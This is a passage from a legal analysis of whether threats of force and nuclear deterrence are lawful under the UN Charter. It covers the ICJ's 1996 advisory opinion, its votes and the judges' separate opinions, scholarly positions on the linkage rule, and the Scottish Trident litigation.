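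They argue for loosening the linkage rule in this way because applying it strictly creates a paradox. Force is necessary only when no peaceful alternative is left, and a threat is one of the alternatives. A state could therefore, they say, threaten force only once it is clear that threats will not work. This paradox arises only if one tests necessity when the threat is made. Hood and Cormier test it when the force would be used. By the time a state has to carry out the threat "if you invade, we will repel you", the invasion has happened and the threat has failed, so force may well be necessary.

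Letting states threaten what they may not do is also a problem, because a threat of an unlawful nuclear strike is credible only if the enemy believes the government is willing to break the law. A rule allowing such threats would protect a government best when it was bluffing, and outsiders cannot tell when it is. Some lawyers also doubt that a threat can be self-defence at all. Rosalyn Higgins, then an ICJ judge, wrote in 2004 that she was "unconvinced" that measures without force fall under Article 51. Her doubt counts against Green and Grimal's theory but not against the linkage rule, which requires only that the threatened force be lawful.

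Sturchler, whose 2007 book has the longest treatment of the subject, holds a position between unlimited deterrence and Kleczkowska's ban. Sturchler's chapter *Countervailing threats or: threats in self-defence* describes two rival models of what threats do. In the deterrence model, firm threats prevent wars, and sterner resistance might have stopped Hitler. In the spiral model, each side's defensive measures frighten the other into taking its own, until a war starts that neither wanted. Sturchler thinks both models fit some of the history. No state has claimed an unlimited right to threaten in self-defence, so the law has to set limits, but it is difficult to decide where.

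According to Green and Grimal, Sturchler sees "no ambiguity" in the law when a state threatens force to make an attacker stop. He mentions the argument that no threat is lawful before an attack but does not adopt it, suggesting that this view may defeat the Charter's purpose. He also separates a purely defensive reply to a threat ("if you attack, we will respond") from an aggressive one ("we will attack because you threatened us"). This distinction is sensible. After bombing an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, Israel threatened other nuclear sites in the region that it considered dangerous. Its neighbours could not avoid an attack simply by not attacking Israel, and the General Assembly called such threats a violation of the Charter.

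These views have different consequences for deterrence. If Kleczkowska is right, a standing deterrent threat is unlawful as long as it succeeds, because the attack that would justify it never happens. This applies to conventional weapons as well as nuclear ones. A government could avoid this conclusion only by arguing that its deterrent is not a threat, perhaps because it names no target.

On Hood and Cormier's reading, deterrence in peacetime can be lawful if the state threatens only necessary and proportionate force in response to an armed attack. A conventional army meant to hold a border easily meets this condition. Whether a nuclear doctrine meets it depends on the doctrine's contents, and the Court took much the same approach to deterrence in paragraph 48 of its opinion. A state may therefore be able to lawfully threaten to use some nuclear weapons in some situations, but not to destroy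 its enemy's cities.

Green and Grimal's approach has almost the opposite effect. It rules out a standing deterrent when no attack is imminent, but in a crisis it could permit nuclear threats that nobody could lawfully carry out. It fits crisis counter-deployments, such as those made in response to Iraq's move towards Kuwait in 1994, but it fits defensive alliances badly, because their members promise for decades, without any imminent danger, to fight whoever attacks one of them. Green and Grimal suggest that such pacts do not breach Article 2(4) because states have long accepted them. But states have accepted many other peacetime warnings too, which is a reason to prefer Hood and Cormier's reading.

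### Is a threat a lesser wrong than force?

The lawyer Romana Sadurska challenged the linkage rule in 1988, before the Court adopted it. She argued that a threat is a lesser wrong than force and may be acceptable where force would not be. A threat does not destroy anything, and a successful one can settle a dispute before anybody is killed. Sadurska also pointed out that governments often approve of other states' threats or reluctantly tolerate them. In *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy*, Reichberg and Syse start from a similar intuition that threats by themselves do no direct and tangible harm.

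Sadurska's best example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States threatened to use force against ships that defied its naval quarantine of Cuba. She thought a state could have a legitimate security concern even where it had no right to strike first. Many governments at the time regarded the quarantine as lawful. Green and Grimal agree that the threat may have been necessary but that an attack on Cuba would not have been, because negotiation was still possible and eventually resolved the crisis.

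One reply is that tolerance of threats is poor evidence of what the law allows. Roscini argues that states react to both threats and actual force according to their political interests and how the incident turns out. If so, a government's silence about an ally's threat does not show that it considers threats less unlawful than actual force.

The Charter's ban on threats protects a state's freedom to decide for itself, and a threat can take that freedom away without a shot being fired, as Hácha's surrender in Berlin in 1939 showed. Sadurska is right that a threat usually does less damage than a war, but that is a better reason to punish threats more mildly than to permit them. The law likewise punishes attempted robbery less severely than completed robbery but still forbids it.

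It is also hard to know in advance which threats will prevent violence. In October 1998 NATO threatened Yugoslavia with air strikes over its repression in Kosovo, without the Security Council's authorisation. In March 1999, in remarks that Kleczkowska quotes, Tony Blair told the House of Commons that the threat had been successful, "at least, for a while". NATO started bombing the next day and continued until June. A supporter of Sadurska's argument could say that the threat brought several months of relative calm. But once NATO had made the threat, backing down would have damaged its credibility, so the threat may also have made the bombing more likely. Under a rule that excused threats for preventing force, the legality of NATO's threat might have changed between October and March.

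### Can a threat be unlawful when the force would be lawful?

Sturchler raises the opposite possibility, that a threat might be illegal "even if the projected use would not be". This would not contradict the 1996 opinion, because the Court never said that lawful force always makes a threat lawful. One reason to take the idea seriously is that self-defence may be easier to abuse as an excuse for threats than for force, because a government that only threatens can point to an attack that may never happen, while one that goes to war has to point to an attack that others can check. In a tense dispute, even a sincere defensive threat can also start the spiral of fear that Sturchler describes.

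Kleczkowska argues that once a state has begun to use force in self-defence, it may no longer make threats on the same grounds, because they would only increase tensions. This is hard to accept, because a defender could then lawfully bomb an invading column but could not first tell it to withdraw or face bombing. If the purpose of the law is to reduce violence, it should encourage that warning.

The idea that a threat can be unlawful even when the force threatened would be lawful works better for threats that pair defensive words with another purpose. Suppose a government masses troops on a border, promises to use them only if attacked, and presents its neighbour with a list of trade demands on the same day. The spoken threat passes the linkage test because defensive force would be lawful, but the neighbour will still understand that refusing the demands is dangerous. It seems simpler to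 treat this as two threats, one spoken and one implied, than as a single unlawful threat of lawful force. The implied threat fails the linkage test because using force to win trade concessions would be unlawful.

### Vague threats

The linkage rule is hardest to apply when a threat leaves out the facts on which its lawfulness depends. At a press conference in November 1950, during the Korean War, President Truman said that the United States would take "whatever steps are necessary to meet the military situation". A reporter asked whether that included the atomic bomb, and Truman answered that it included "every weapon we have". He did not say how many bombs the United States might use, or where. Governments have good reason to be vague, because an enemy that knows the plan can prepare for it.

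Hood and Cormier describe three ways to deal with vague wartime threats under humanitarian law, and judges applying the Charter would face the same choice. One is to assume that any use of the weapons would be lawful. Another is to treat a vague threat as unlawful unless it clearly promises to stay within the law. The third is to apply the law only to threats that are reasonably specific. Hood and Cormier find the third approach unsatisfactory because Truman was addressing a particular enemy in the middle of a war.

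Each option has a drawback. Giving the benefit of the doubt rewards vagueness, because a vague threat would be presumed lawful even though its target has to fear the worst. Presuming the worst would condemn harmless statements such as "we will defend ourselves by all available means", which almost every government has made. Requiring threats to be specific would exempt many of the most frightening ones. Proportionality is also hard to judge in advance. Green and Grimal call it an impossible calculation, since neither the attack nor the response has happened yet.

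Some threats can be judged without knowing the details of the attack they are meant to deter. Destroying every city in an invader's country, for example, would be excessive however the invasion unfolded. For vaguer threats, judges could consider the state's published plans, weapons and deployments, much as the Georgia mission inferred hostile intent from the features of a military exercise. If a state has only large warheads and aims them at cities, a promise to use "all available means" is fairly specific. If it also has small weapons and says nothing about its targets, the same promise could cover both lawful and unlawful strikes, and the linkage rule does not determine which to assume.

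## What did states argue and the Court decide about deterrence in 1996?

The International Court of Justice has considered the legality of nuclear deterrence only once, in its advisory opinion of 8 July 1996. All fourteen judges agreed that a nuclear threat, like any other threat of force, can violate the Charter. They did not say whether deterrence violates it, and they split seven to seven on the part of the opinion that came closest to answering that question.

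### How the question reached the Court

The case began with private campaigners. The *Statement of the Government of the United Kingdom* (1995) traces their campaign to a 1987 conference in New York that American and Soviet lawyers' groups sponsored. An international association of lawyers against nuclear arms grew out of the conference. In January 1992 the association, a peace organisation and a physicians' organisation set up the World Court Project, which lobbied governments to ask the Court for an opinion on whether nuclear weapons are illegal.

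The World Health Organization (WHO) was the first to ask the Court, in May 1993, whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its obligations under international law, given the effects on health and the environment. Thirty-five states submitted statements, and most argued that it would, according to the *Memorial of the Government of the Republic of Nauru* (1995). The Court refused to answer because it lacked jurisdiction. A specialised UN agency may ask only about matters within its own work, and the judges thought that the WHO's work covered the health effects of nuclear weapons but not their legality. The WHO had asked only about use, so an answer would not have covered threats anyway.

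In November 1993, Indonesia proposed a broader request in the UN General Assembly on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mainly developing countries. The sponsors dropped it that year, citing progress on disarmament, but brought it back in 1994. France moved that the Assembly take no action, but the motion failed by 68 votes to 58. On 15 December 1994 the Assembly adopted resolution 49/75 K by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions. The resolution asked the Court whether international law permits states to threaten or use nuclear weapons "in any circumstance".

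The 78 votes in favour were 64 per cent of the votes cast for or against. The Charter requires two thirds for "important questions", and this was arguably one, but the Court said that it would not consider how the votes had fallen. It also dismissed the problem that the French text could mean "in every circumstance", which would have made it easy to answer no.

Twenty-eight states filed written statements, and twenty-two spoke at hearings in The Hague between 30 October and 15 November 1995. Japan's delegation included the mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. China was the only permanent member of the Security Council that took no part. India and North Korea, which both have nuclear weapons today, filed statements. The Government of Nauru lists both among the states that had argued in the WHO case that using nuclear weapons violates international law.

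Britain complained that the campaigners claimed to have prepared several states' statements in the WHO case. There is some evidence of their influence. Nauru's memorial cites a model brief that the lawyer Peter Weiss helped write, and the International Court of Justice's *Public sitting held on Wednesday 15 November 1995* (1995) lists Weiss as an expert on Malaysia's delegation. But governments often rely on outside lawyers, and the complaint does not affect whether the arguments were right.

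### The case against deterrence

Nauru, a Pacific island state without armed forces, focused its argument on threats. It argued that deterrence is meaningless unless a state is credibly willing to use its weapons, so "deterrence" equals "threat to use". It cited a 1993 manual in which the American Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that deterrence rests on real capabilities and "the national determination to use those forces if necessary".

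Nauru then argued that no exception in the Charter covers such a threat, and that nothing in Article 51 "sanctions a standing threat" against anyone. Kleczkowska later took much the same view of threats made before an attack.

Nauru's other main argument, which did not depend on Article 51, was that any use of nuclear weapons would be illegal and that threatening a serious illegal act is itself illegal. To support the second point, it surveyed the criminal codes of countries including France, Germany, Nigeria and the Philippines, all of which punish certain threats even if nobody carries them out. Such codes can matter in international law because general principles that national legal systems share are one of its sources.

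The two arguments are hard to reconcile. In the second, Nauru conceded that no state can lose the right "to threaten harm as a means of self-defense", provided that the harm would be lawful. If so, a threat made before an attack is not unlawful merely because it is a standing threat. Nauru's case then depends on its claim that nuclear weapons can never be used lawfully, which concerns humanitarian law more than threats.

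Nauru also argued that a nuclear arsenal is a threat "by its very existence", whatever its owner says about it. It compared nuclear powers to companies that dominate a market, and quoted a European judgment that a dominant company's "very presence" weakens competition. But the quoted passage defines abuse of a dominant position, which also requires the company to use methods that differ from normal competition. The comparison therefore suggests that a powerful state must do something with its power before it breaks the law. Nauru accepted that not every disparity of power is a threat in law.

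In its statement on the WHO's question, Malaysia argued that the doctrine of deterrence is "entirely contrary" to humanitarian law. It said that "assured destruction", the policy of guaranteeing that an attacker would be destroyed in return, is unlawful if it includes deliberate attacks on civilians, even in reply to a nuclear strike. It compared nuclear retaliation to torture, which a state may not use even against an enemy that tortures. It also complained that smaller nations had to live with threats of annihilation in a "legal no-man's land". Qatar and San Marino took the same side, and both sent speakers to the hearings.

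Malaysia's argument is narrower and stronger than Nauru's claim about possession, because Malaysia identified the force that a state is threatening and explained why that force would be unlawful. But the argument works best against a threat to destroy cities. To condemn every form of deterrence, Malaysia also had to show that no nuclear weapon could be used without indiscriminate harm.

### The case for deterrence

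The nuclear powers that took part began by arguing that the Court should not rule. The United States called the question "vague and abstract" and warned that an opinion could undermine progress on disarmament. Britain and France made similar objections, as did several allies. Britain argued that nobody could answer the question without considering the "numerous different combinations of circumstances" in which a state might threaten or use nuclear weapons.

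Some states argued that the Court, if it answered, should look for a prohibition. They relied on the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which the Court's predecessor had said that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed. They reasoned that a state may do whatever no rule forbids, so the General Assembly should have asked whether nuclear weapons are prohibited, not whether they are permitted. In a statement quoted by The President and the Bomb, a website on American nuclear policy, the United States maintained that there was "no general prohibition in conventional or customary international law" on nuclear threats or use.

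Britain argued that the legality of an actual nuclear strike would depend first on whether the state was entitled to defend itself and had met the conditions of self-defence, and then on whether the strike complied with humanitarian law. It gave examples of strikes that might be lawful, such as a low-yield weapon fired at warships on the high seas or at troops in a sparsely populated area. Because the Assembly had asked about "any circumstance", Britain needed only one lawful example to defeat a total ban.

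According to the International Court of Justice, states that defended deterrence also argued that they had always reserved the right to use nuclear weapons in self-defence against an attack threatening their vital security interests. They said the weapons had gone unused since 1945 only because no situation that might justify their use had arisen. They pointed out that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) accepts that five states possess nuclear weapons. Those five had also promised not to use nuclear weapons against most states without them, and the defenders thought these promises would make no sense if every use were already illegal.

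Nauru drew the opposite conclusion from the same promises, arguing that states would not need assurances against a lawful act. Neither inference is convincing, because governments sometimes promise to refrain from lawful acts and sometimes repeat duties they already have. The conditions attached to the promises are better evidence. When France joined a protocol to the treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone, it declared that its promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons there did not affect its right of self-defence. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union also reserved some freedom of action. No party to the treaty objected, although the promises protected them.

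None of the states defending deterrence claimed a right to threaten force that it would be unlawful to use. Russia, Britain and the United States each told the Court that the laws of war apply to nuclear weapons. A government could have used Sadurska's 1988 argument that a threat is a lesser wrong than force, and added that a terrible threat is justified because it prevents a terrible war. But the states had a practical reason not to argue this, because a government that defended a right to threaten unlawful force would be admitting that its own plans were unlawful.

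Both sides agreed that a state could not lawfully threaten a use of force that would itself be unlawful, so they argued mostly about whether any use of nuclear weapons could be lawful. The Court also focused on use, and dealt with threats under the Charter in two paragraphs.

### The Court's reasoning

The International Court of Justice began with the Charter. Some states had argued that a nuclear response could never be proportionate, because it would probably lead to a wider nuclear war. The Court said only that a state relying on self-defence must take that risk into account. It did not try to measure the risk or decide whether any nuclear weapon is precise enough to limit it.

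After stating the linkage rule in paragraph 47, the Court turned in paragraph 48 to the argument that possession is itself an unlawful threat. It accepted that possession "may indeed justify an inference of preparedness" to use nuclear weapons, and that deterrence works only if the intention to use them is credible. But it said that whether deterrence is unlawful depends on the "particular use of force envisaged". A deterrent threat is unlawful if that use would be directed against a state's territorial integrity or political independence, or against the purposes of the United Nations. If the use is meant as defence, the threat is unlawful if the use would "necessarily violate" the principles of necessity and proportionality.

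The Court never explicitly said that possession is lawful, but under this test possession alone cannot violate the Charter. Two states could own identical weapons but have different legal positions because one planned to use them for conquest and the other to stop an invasion. The word "necessarily" also helps states that rely on deterrence because, taken literally, it means that a defensive posture violates the Charter only if the planned use could never be necessary and proportionate. The Court did not apply the test to any state's weapons or plans.

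Next the Court looked for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. It rejected the argument that the old bans on poison and poisonous gas cover them, since states had always understood those bans to cover only weapons whose main effect is to poison or asphyxiate. It thought the treaties limiting the testing, spread and deployment of nuclear weapons might foreshadow a general ban, but did not amount to one.

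Deterrence mattered most on the harder question of whether customary law prohibited the use of nuclear weapons. Opponents of nuclear weapons argued that fifty years without a nuclear attack showed both the consistent practice and the *opinio juris*, or belief in a legal duty, that a customary rule requires. In paragraph 67 the Court said it did "not intend to pronounce" on the policy of deterrence, but noted that a number of states had followed it for most of the Cold War and still did. Because states were "profoundly divided" over what the non-use meant, the Court could not find *opinio juris*.

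The opponents also cited General Assembly resolutions, starting in 1961, which declared that using nuclear weapons would violate the Charter. The Court answered that many states had voted against several of them or abstained. In paragraph 73 it nevertheless took the resolutions as a sign that a very large part of the international community wanted an express ban, and wrote of a "nascent *opinio juris*". But it said that the "still strong adherence to the practice of deterrence" was hampering the emergence of a customary ban.

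The Court declined to judge deterrence but still gave it legal weight, as a reason why no ban had formed. These positions are compatible, since a court can report that important states reject a proposed rule without approving of what they do. But the result favours states that rely on deterrence, because their continued practice helps to prevent the rule that would condemn it.

The Court then applied humanitarian law. It described the use of nuclear weapons as "scarcely reconcilable" with the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid unnecessary suffering, but said it did not know enough to conclude that every use would break the law. It also did not accept the British and American argument about small weapons, because the states making it had not specified when using them would be justified or shown that a limited strike would not escalate.

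In paragraph 78 the Court added that if a planned use of weapons would violate humanitarian law, a threat to use them that way "would also be contrary to that law". This matters to the dispute over whether such a threat violates Article 2(4), because the Court here based the violation on humanitarian law and did not mention the Charter. The Court did not explain how humanitarian law, which governs armed conflicts, could apply to a threat made in peacetime.

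In paragraph 96 the Court cited every state's "fundamental right" to survival, and therefore its right to defend itself when its survival is at stake. It said it could not ignore deterrence, which "an appreciable section of the international community" had practised for many years, or the conditions that nuclear powers had attached to their promises not to use nuclear weapons. It therefore concluded in paragraph 97 that it could not say whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons if its own survival were at stake.

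### The reply and the votes

The Court gave its formal answer in paragraph 105. It voted first on whether to answer, then on each of the six parts of its reply.

| Part | What the Court decided | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To comply with the Assembly's request | 13 to 1 |
| 2A | No rule of customary or treaty law specifically authorises nuclear threats or use | Unanimous |
| 2B | No rule of customary or treaty law bans nuclear threats or use comprehensively and universally | 11 to 3 |
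| 2C | A nuclear threat or use that is contrary to Article 2(4) and fails to meet all the requirements of Article 51 is unlawful | Unanimous |
| 2D | A nuclear threat or use should also comply with humanitarian law and with treaties and undertakings on nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
| 2E | Nuclear threats or use would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but the Court cannot say whether they would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival is at stake | 7 to 7, carried by the President's casting vote |
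| 2F | States must negotiate in good faith on complete nuclear disarmament and bring the negotiations to a conclusion | Unanimous |

Parts 2A and 2B largely offset each other, since opponents of nuclear weapons could cite 2A's finding that no law specifically authorises them, and the nuclear powers could cite 2B's finding that no law bans them outright. 2B matters more because the Court had said earlier that weapons do not need a specific authorisation. Judges Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma voted against 2B.

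Part 2C applies the Charter's ordinary rules to nuclear threats. This is close to a tautology, since nobody had argued that a threat could violate Article 2(4), fail the test of self-defence and still be lawful. It is still useful because it rules out treating deterrence as a purely political matter outside the Charter, so a government that makes a nuclear threat has to be able to justify it as self-defence.

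Fourteen judges voted on 2E instead of the usual fifteen, and they split seven to seven. Mohammed Bedjaoui, the Algerian president of the Court, voted in favour and then carried it with his casting vote. Judges Ranjeva, Herczegh, Shi, Fleischhauer, Vereshchetin and Ferrari Bravo also voted in favour. Vice-President Schwebel and Judges Oda, Guillaume, Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry, Koroma and Higgins voted against.

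The tied vote understates the judges' support for the first half of 2E. They had to vote on both halves together, and those who voted no had incompatible reasons. In the International Court of Justice's summary of the individual opinions, Koroma agrees that nuclear threats and use would violate the law of armed conflict, and objects only to the word "generally". Weeramantry thought both were illegal in all circumstances. Together with the seven who voted yes, at least nine of the fourteen judges believed that nuclear weapons were at least generally unlawful. Even Schwebel, who voted no, called that conclusion "not unreasonable".

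The second half had less support than the vote suggests. Fleischhauer voted for it but wrote that the Court could and should have gone further. Schwebel, Guillaume, Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry, Koroma and Higgins also wanted more than a statement of uncertainty. Half the judges therefore thought the law gave an answer but disagreed on what it was.

The wording of 2E also leaves the legality of peacetime deterrence unclear. In paragraph 97 the Court had discussed only the use of nuclear weapons in an extreme case of self-defence, but in 2E it wrote "threat or use" without explaining the addition. If a state may make the threat only while its survival is at stake, a peacetime deterrent falls outside the exception and is "generally" unlawful. If a state may make the threat at any time, provided it threatens to use the weapons only in such a case, the same deterrent may be lawful. The Court did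 not choose between these readings, though the second fits the linkage rule better, because under that rule a threat's legality depends on the force threatened.

The Court also left open whose survival counts. In paragraph 97 it referred to a state's own survival, and in paragraph 2E to the survival of "a State", which could include an ally. It did not rule on wartime reprisals, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make an enemy stop violating the law. It said only that proportionality would limit any right to them. This gap is serious because a government that threatens to destroy an enemy's cities if its own are destroyed would probably have to justify the strike as a reprisal.

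### The judges on deterrence

Several judges wrote separately because they thought the Court had treated deterrence wrongly. Shi Jiuyong of China voted for every part of the reply but objected to giving deterrence any role in forming customary law. He called it a policy instrument of some nuclear powers and their allies, with no legal value for deciding whether a customary ban exists. He argued that these states, though powerful, were a small part of the international community, and that the law treats all states as equals.

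Shi was right that military power does not give a state extra votes in making law, but customary law is not made just by counting states either. In a 1969 case about the North Sea continental shelf, the Court looked for practice that included the states specially affected by a proposed rule. The states most affected by a ban on nuclear weapons are those that have them, so their opposition is relevant even if they are few.

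Luigi Ferrari Bravo of Italy went further, arguing that the General Assembly had already declared nuclear weapons unlawful in its first resolution, in January 1946, and that deterrence had then stopped that rule from developing. He also argued that deterrence had widened the gap between the ban in Article 2(4) and the right of self-defence in Article 51. He thought the original prohibition survived at least enough to make it harder for the nuclear powers to justify their policies. The 1946 resolution is weak support for this, because it set up a commission to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons, which does not by itself make them illegal.

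Stephen Schwebel, the Court's American vice-president, concluded from the practice of the nuclear powers that threats to use nuclear weapons must sometimes be lawful. In a passage reproduced by LASG, an American disarmament group, he wrote that these states keep their forces ready to fire "365 days a year, 24 hours of every day", and that a threat of possible use "inheres" in deterrence. Nauru had said almost the same thing, but inferred that deterrence must be illegal. Schwebel's reason for disagreeing was that the permanent members of the Security Council had made such threats openly for decades with the support of many other states.

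This agreement between opponents is a good reason to doubt the argument that deterrence falls outside Article 2(4) because it is not a threat, but it does not show which conclusion is right. Openly repeating an act can help create a right to do it if other states accept the practice as lawful. Many states had protested every year in the General Assembly, although they had also accepted treaties and promises that assumed nuclear weapons would remain.

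Schwebel's example was the Gulf War of 1991, in which Iraq did not use chemical or biological weapons against the American-led coalition. He thought that a threat Iraq had understood as nuclear might have been the reason, and called the threat "not only eminently lawful but intensely desirable". But Iraq may have held back for other reasons, and even if the threat saved many lives, it was not necessarily lawful. The example also goes well beyond the case that the Court left open, because Iraqi chemical weapons could have killed many coalition soldiers without endangering the survival of the United States. Schwebel could justify the threat only if states had a right to use nuclear weapons in some less extreme situations.

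Gilbert Guillaume of France argued that the Court had implicitly recognised "the legality of policies of deterrence". In his view, international law could not deprive a state of its only means of ensuring its survival, because the Charter describes self-defence as an inherent right. If the Court found that the law gave no guidance when a state's survival was at stake, he reasoned, states were free to act as they saw fit, including by threatening to use nuclear weapons.

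Bedjaoui, who had cast the deciding vote, rejected that reading. In his declaration, quoted in Abolition Forum's *Nuclear Weapons*, he denied that the Court was "leaving the door ajar to recognition of the legality" of nuclear threats or use. He also wrote that even a state fighting for its survival must obey the basic rules of humanitarian law. Guillaume's conclusion depends on the *Lotus* principle that states may do whatever the law does not forbid, and the Court had said it did not need to settle the debate over that principle. A court that says it does not know whether an act is legal has not declared it legal. Even if Guillaume was right, his argument covers only a deterrent that a state would use to save itself from destruction.

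Carl-August Fleischhauer of Germany reached a similar result for different reasons. He saw humanitarian law and self-defence as principles of equal rank that conflict over nuclear weapons. He thought a total ban would sacrifice self-defence, while an unlimited right to use them would sacrifice humanitarian law. He would have allowed nuclear weapons as a last resort for a state under attack with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or otherwise facing a threat to its existence. The response would still have to be proportionate, so he thought the margin for lawful threats or use was "extremely narrow". The weak point in his argument is the claim that the two principles conflict, because the Court itself had said that lawful self-defence must also comply with humanitarian law. This suggests that the two apply together and neither has to give way.

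Christopher Weeramantry of Sri Lanka and Abdul Koroma of Sierra Leone considered the threat and use of nuclear weapons illegal in every circumstance. Weeramantry argued that no credible legal system could permit an act capable of destroying the civilisation to which it belongs. Koroma objected that the Court had addressed the survival of the state when the Assembly had asked about the weapons. He also objected that a government considering a nuclear strike would decide for itself whether its survival was at stake. Governments make the initial decision in every claim of self-defence and answer to others later, but after a nuclear war there might be nobody left to review that decision.

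### Did the Court avoid the question?

Schwebel accused the Court of concluding that it had "no opinion" on the age's most important question about force. Rosalyn Higgins of Britain called the second half of 2E unnecessary and wrong in law. She also criticised the first half, because the Court had not shown step by step how the rules of humanitarian law led to it. Mohamed Shahabuddeen of Guyana thought the Court had to decide whether a state's need to defend itself could be reconciled with the need not to endanger the human species and, if not, which should give way. He saw no gap in the law or the facts that prevented the Court from answering "one way or another".

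Vladlen Vereshchetin of Russia defended the outcome, arguing that a court giving an advisory opinion has to state the law as it is and cannot be blamed for indecision if the law is inconclusive. This is a good answer on customary law, where states were divided and the Court had no power to create a ban for them. It is less convincing on humanitarian law, because the Court had already said what those rules require and that they apply to nuclear weapons. It only had to apply them.

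The other defence is that nobody can judge deterrence in the abstract. Britain had argued this before the hearings, and under paragraph 48 of the Court's opinion, whether deterrence is lawful depends on the particular use of force a state envisages. This defence has considerable merit, because a plan to sink an invading fleet and a plan to burn the invader's capital are both forms of deterrence, and a single verdict on the two would be worthless.

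But the Court had rejected this argument when the same states used it to try to stop the case. It said then that it could answer any legal question, "abstract or otherwise", and would not have to write "scenarios". It later said it could not answer fully because the facts before it were limited. The Court had at least warned that it might accept a request and still be unable to answer it completely. Still, it could have asked the nuclear powers for more detail. It complained in paragraph 94 that none of them had specified when a limited nuclear strike would be justified, then treated their silence as a reason not to decide. Governments that kept their plans vague to strengthen deterrence therefore also gained a legal advantage.

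The Court could also have ruled on some kinds of threat without knowing any state's plans. It had said that states must never make civilians the object of attack, and that a threat to violate humanitarian law is itself contrary to that law. It follows that a threat to attack civilians deliberately is unlawful, whatever the circumstances. Such a ruling might have had broad support. Schwebel, the strongest defender of deterrence on the bench, did not accept that a strike killing "many millions" and making much of the earth uninhabitable could be lawful. A finding limited to threats of that kind would have left the question of smaller weapons undecided, but it would have given governments much more guidance than 2E does.

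On most questions about deterrence, though, the divisions among the judges explain the result better than evasion does. Guillaume and Fleischhauer would have allowed nuclear weapons as a last resort, Schwebel would have allowed somewhat more, and Weeramantry and Koroma would not have allowed them at all. None of these positions had a majority.

Governments on both sides kept their positions after the opinion. In May 1997, a British minister told Parliament that the opinion required no change of policy and that Britain would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances of self-defence, including the defence of its NATO allies (Hansard, *HC Deb 22 May 1997 vol 294 cc135-6W*, 1997). When an MP asked in January 2001 what the government had done to implement the opinion, the answer began with "None" (Hansard, *HC Deb 25 January 2001 vol 361 c666W*, 2001). The Government of Malaysia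 has continued to present an annual resolution on the opinion in the General Assembly, based on the duty to negotiate disarmament in 2F, one of the parts on which every judge had agreed.

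## Does nuclear deterrence pass the Court's test?

In paragraph 48 of its 1996 opinion the Court made the legality of a deterrent depend on the use of force envisaged, but it did not apply that test to any state. The case that deterrence fails the test has four premises:

1. A state that practises deterrence signals that it is ready to use nuclear weapons.
2. The signal is credible.
3. The signal has an identifiable state as its target.
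4. The use of nuclear weapons that the state has in mind would necessarily break the rules of self-defence or humanitarian law.

If all four are true of a state, its posture is an unlawful threat, even if it never fires a weapon. The argument has to be made for each nuclear power separately, because their weapons, enemies and plans differ.

### Does deterrence signal readiness?

A threat is an act of communication, and some lawyers doubt that deterrence communicates one. In *Resorting to the Use of Force in Nuclear Operations*, Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg (2021) argue that a state does not make a threat merely by acquiring nuclear weapons or taking precautions for its own security. They also note that the Court never expressly said whether a policy of deterrence communicates a threat, and may have avoided the question on purpose.

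They are right about mere possession, but a state cannot deter others without communicating something to them. The United States conceded something close to this at the 1995 hearings. *The Inadmissibility of Nuclear Threats* (Burroughs 2024) recounts that US counsel told the judges the policy of deterrence could not be separated from the legality of using the weapons.

Israel is the exception. It has not acknowledged having nuclear weapons, so it has no declared policy on using them. Other governments believe the weapons exist and act accordingly, but anyone arguing that Israel has signalled a threat to use them would have to rely on leaks, hints and silence.

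### Is the signal credible?

The usual objection is that no sane government would carry out a nuclear threat against another nuclear power. Governments know this and try to overcome it. *The Unlawfulness of the United Kingdom's Policy of Nuclear Deterrence* (Moxley, 2001) cites a 1995 paper in which the American military command responsible for nuclear weapons recommended letting enemies think the United States might become "irrational and vindictive if its vital interests are attacked".

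Nuclear powers also spend heavily to make their threats credible. Moxley cites evidence from a 1999 Scottish trial that the crew of a British submarine could aim its missiles at stored targets within 10 to 15 minutes. Hood and Cormier use a low standard, under which a threat is credible if the state might carry it out, and all eight declared nuclear powers meet it. To deny this, a government would have to announce that its deterrent was a bluff.

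### Does the signal have a target?

Most of the disagreement is about whether a threat must have a specific target. In their 2026 paper, Hood and Cormier conclude that most doctrines do not breach Article 2(4), but only because states address them to the world at large. Their 2024 paper, *Nuclear Threats Under International Law Part I*, was more tentative. It reported that lawyers and governments disagreed about whether a specific target was required, which made it difficult to conclude that the law currently prohibits general deterrence. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg are confident that a deterrent against states in general does not threaten any particular state.

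Two Scottish courts reached opposite conclusions about whether Britain's deployment of Trident nuclear missiles was lawful. On 8 June 1999 three peace campaigners damaged equipment on the *Maytime*, a vessel moored in Loch Goil in western Scotland that supported Britain's Trident submarines. At their trial they argued that deploying Trident was a crime under international law and that they had acted to prevent it. The presiding sheriff directed the jury to acquit them. In a passage Moxley quotes, the sheriff held that the deployment could be construed as a threat and so infringed international law. The Lord Advocate, Scotland's chief law officer, then referred the legal questions to the High Court of Justiciary, the country's highest criminal court. On 30 March 2001 the High Court ruled that the sheriff was wrong on the law, though its ruling could not undo the acquittals. The ruling appears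 in the International Law Reports as *Lord Advocate's Reference No 1 of 2000* (2021).

The judges accepted for the sake of argument that each warhead had a yield of 100 to 120 kilotons, roughly eight to ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb, and that its effects would inevitably be indiscriminate, as the campaigners claimed. They also accepted the campaigners' claim that the government was willing to use such weapons, and not only in reply to a nuclear attack. Even so, they found nothing unlawful. They said that humanitarian law regulates armed conflict, not states' peacetime conduct, and that "broadly deterrent conduct, with no specific target and no immediate demands" was not the kind of threat that international law treats like the use of force.

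They contrasted a youngster who brandishes a knife at someone a foot away with a person who says that he would resort to violence in some circumstances. In their view, only the first resembles the threats that the law forbids. They accepted that Britain could cross the line in a crisis by taking a step that made the threat specific.

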